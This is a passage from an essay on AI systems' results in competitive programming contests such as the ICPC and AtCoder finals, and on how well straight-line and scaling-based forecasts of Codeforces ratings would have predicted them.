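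Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, and no university team solved it. The task was to open, close or partly open the ducts in a network so that liquid filled every reservoir as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem then reduces the original problem to finding the priorities that restrict the flow most. These priorities lie at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. A program can find that point by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that can't contain the minimum.

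The students, however, solved both problems that Gemini missed. Even at this level, the difficulty of a problem evidently differed between humans and machines, so a forecast based on how many students solve a problem could be very inaccurate for any one problem.

Repeated submissions don't seem to explain the results. A commenter in a Codeforces thread by jonathanirvings counted one submission for each of the first 11 problems OpenAI solved and nine for the last, and 17 in total for the ten Gemini solved. But nobody outside the companies knows how many programs the systems wrote before submitting. Lin and Cheng describe several Gemini agents that each proposed a solution, ran tests and then revised their work using all the agents' attempts. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not check the system behind them. Others in the thread objected that OpenAI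 had used a special test environment with fewer restrictions than the students'.

A user in the same thread offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat tourist in three out of ten top-division Codeforces contests. The offer got 14 net downvotes, and nobody accepted it.

### AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best contestants to its annual finals. The algorithm division uses ordinary contest problems. In the heuristic division, contestants work for many hours on one problem with no known best answer, such as finding an efficient schedule, and better answers score higher.

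In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic final. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?*. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm final, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

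Between that final and the next, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people. The agent combined models from several companies and found a method in four hours that beat the organisers' intended solution.

OpenAI then won both divisions of the 2026 finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would suit humans, but Psyho said that OpenAI "completely demolished" the humans. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

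AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems in the algorithm final, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, which corresponds to the two easiest problems and problem D. No human solved problem C or E.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, had expected the model to solve every problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In tests on earlier contests, it had usually finished in under an hour. This time it solved the first three problems about as quickly, but D took around three hours and E took longer. Both were harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. A forecast based on earlier contests would therefore have been right about the score but would have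 greatly underestimated the time.

Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little extra software to let it use more test-time compute. Ficek and colleagues report that Nvidia's system also outscored the best human at IOI 2026 in August.

### A line through the ratings

Could someone have forecast this progress simply by drawing a line through past ratings? These are the main published results, leaving out systems that did worse than earlier ones:

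| Date | System | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238 | Places in contests, up to ten submissions per problem |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | about 1620 | 85th percentile, converted on OpenAI's scale |
| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | Places in contests, up to ten submissions |
| December 2024 | o3 | 2727 | The same, with submissions chosen from about 1,000 programs |
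| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | One attempt at each of 222 problems |

OpenAI's later paper gives o3 a rating of 2724, but forecasters at the end of 2024 had the announced figure of 2727.

A backtest can use only the ratings known at each date. At the end of 2022 there was only one, which is not enough to determine the slope of a line. The table shows the straight-line forecasts that could have been made at the end of 2023 and at the end of 2024. The second line is a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

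| Ratings known at the end of | Slope | Forecast for December 2024 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 points a month | 1830 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 32 points a month | Already known | 2640 |
| Actual rating | | 2727 | 3455 |

The line from 2023 was about 900 points too low after one year and nearly 1,400 too low by February 2026. The line from 2024 was about 800 points too low. Its forecast for 2026 was below the rating o3 already had, because the three earlier systems pulled the line down.

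These failures depend partly on choices that a forecaster could easily have made differently. For example, AlphaCode 2 has no published rating. Google DeepMind described it as falling between two Codeforces ranks that meet at 1900. Using 1900 instead of 1620 raises the first line's forecasts to 2260 and 2680, though both are still much too low.

The choice of data points matters more. At the end of 2024, a line through AlphaCode and o3 would have given 3340 for February 2026, 115 rating points too low. A line through o1 and o3 would have given about 7650. With so few data points, a forecaster could have defended almost any answer, and the accuracy of 3340 is mostly luck. The line through o1 and o3 would have passed 4000 within four months of o3, similar to what Manifold traders were betting on in April 2025.

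The ratings also come from different test conditions. Gemini 3 Deep Think had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while o3 could run code and submit up to ten programs per problem. With one program per problem, o3's results convert to a rating of about 2110. The gain from o3 to Deep Think is 728 points in the published ratings but about 1350 when both systems get one attempt. Even that comparison is rough, because the problems were different.

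Results from 2026 vary just as widely. DeepSeek reported a rating of 3206 for its V4 model. *Solvita* (2026) tested three models on 12 past Codeforces contests. They reached ratings between 2700 and 2850 on their own and at least 3000 inside the researchers' agent system. Progress since o3 could look negligible or very fast, depending on which result a forecaster took as the state of the art.

### Forecasting by date or by size

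A line through ratings by date has time as its only input, so its slope reflects everything developers change between systems, including larger models, more data, more chips and new training methods. Lin and Cheng credit Google's ICPC result to advances in pretraining, post-training, reinforcement learning, multi-step reasoning and parallel attempts. A forecaster can extend the line without knowing about any of these in advance.

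A forecast based on parameters and training data assumes that methods stay the same. It can help a laboratory decide how large to make its next model, but it is a poor guide to how well the best system will perform in three years. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rating rose by about 360 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from AlphaCode's rating of 1238 to o3's 2727 would take a model about 14,000 times larger than AlphaCode's. It would have more than 500 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Nvidia's IOI 2026 model.

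Forecasts by date have their own weakness, because they assume that all the causes of past progress will continue at the same pace. Suppose a is the gain in rating from each tenfold increase in compute, g is the number of such increases per year, and m is the yearly gain from new methods. Then

rating points per year = a × g + m

Between AlphaCode and o3, the rating rose by about 525 points a year. If compute grew tenfold every year, that growth might have added 300 points a year and new methods 225, or compute might have added 100 and methods 425. Both explanations fit the past ratings equally well, but if growth in compute halves, the rating would rise by 375 points a year under the first explanation and 475 under the second. Finding out which is right requires varying compute while holding the method fixed, as the scaling studies do.

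### After first place

Percentile forecasts stop being informative even before a system beats everyone. In Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, traders forecast what share of people an AI would outperform on Codeforces in various years without using extreme amounts of energy. For three of the later years, the forecasts were 98.2%, 98.2% and 98.3%. Differences this small could still correspond to several hundred rating points of expected progress. Once a system finishes first, no later system can finish higher, so the measure has a ceiling effect.

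Ratings based on contest places have the same problem. Under CodeElo's formula, a system that comes first against 12 people, all rated 3500, gets the rating r at which

12 / (1 + 10^((r − 3500)/400)) = 1

This gives about 3920. The result is the same whether the system wins by one minute or solves twice as many problems as anyone else, and averaging over more such wins doesn't raise it.

Using problem difficulty instead helps only while people can still solve some of the problems, because Codeforces estimates difficulty from human results. If 12 contestants rated 3500 attempt a problem with a true difficulty of 3900, there is a 32% chance that none of them solves it. At a difficulty of 4300, the chance is 89%. When nobody solves a problem, the organisers can tell that it is very hard, but not whether its difficulty is closer to 3900 or 4300.

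Solving time could replace contest rank as a measure. OpenAI's system took less than an hour for three of the AtCoder problems and about three hours for the fourth, so a successor could still improve by solving problems of the same difficulty faster. A fair comparison would also have to use the same hardware, since a company can shorten the time by running more attempts in parallel. Forecasters could then predict how much computation a system needs to solve a given contest, an amount that can keep falling long after the score reaches 100%.

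Heuristic contests have no fixed maximum score, but their scores are hard to interpret. A 9.5% lead may reflect a small improvement in method on one problem and days of work on another. Psyho's estimate that humans needed several more days is easier to understand, but measuring that time accurately would require experts to keep working until they caught up, which they might never do.

Researchers could also measure progress by rating the systems against one another, as is done with chess engines. Elo ratings require only opponents who sometimes win, so the opponents can be other systems. Including weaker systems that still lose to some people could link the new ratings to the scale used for people. The contests would need new problems hard enough to separate the systems, and tests reliable enough to mark answers that no human contestant could produce.
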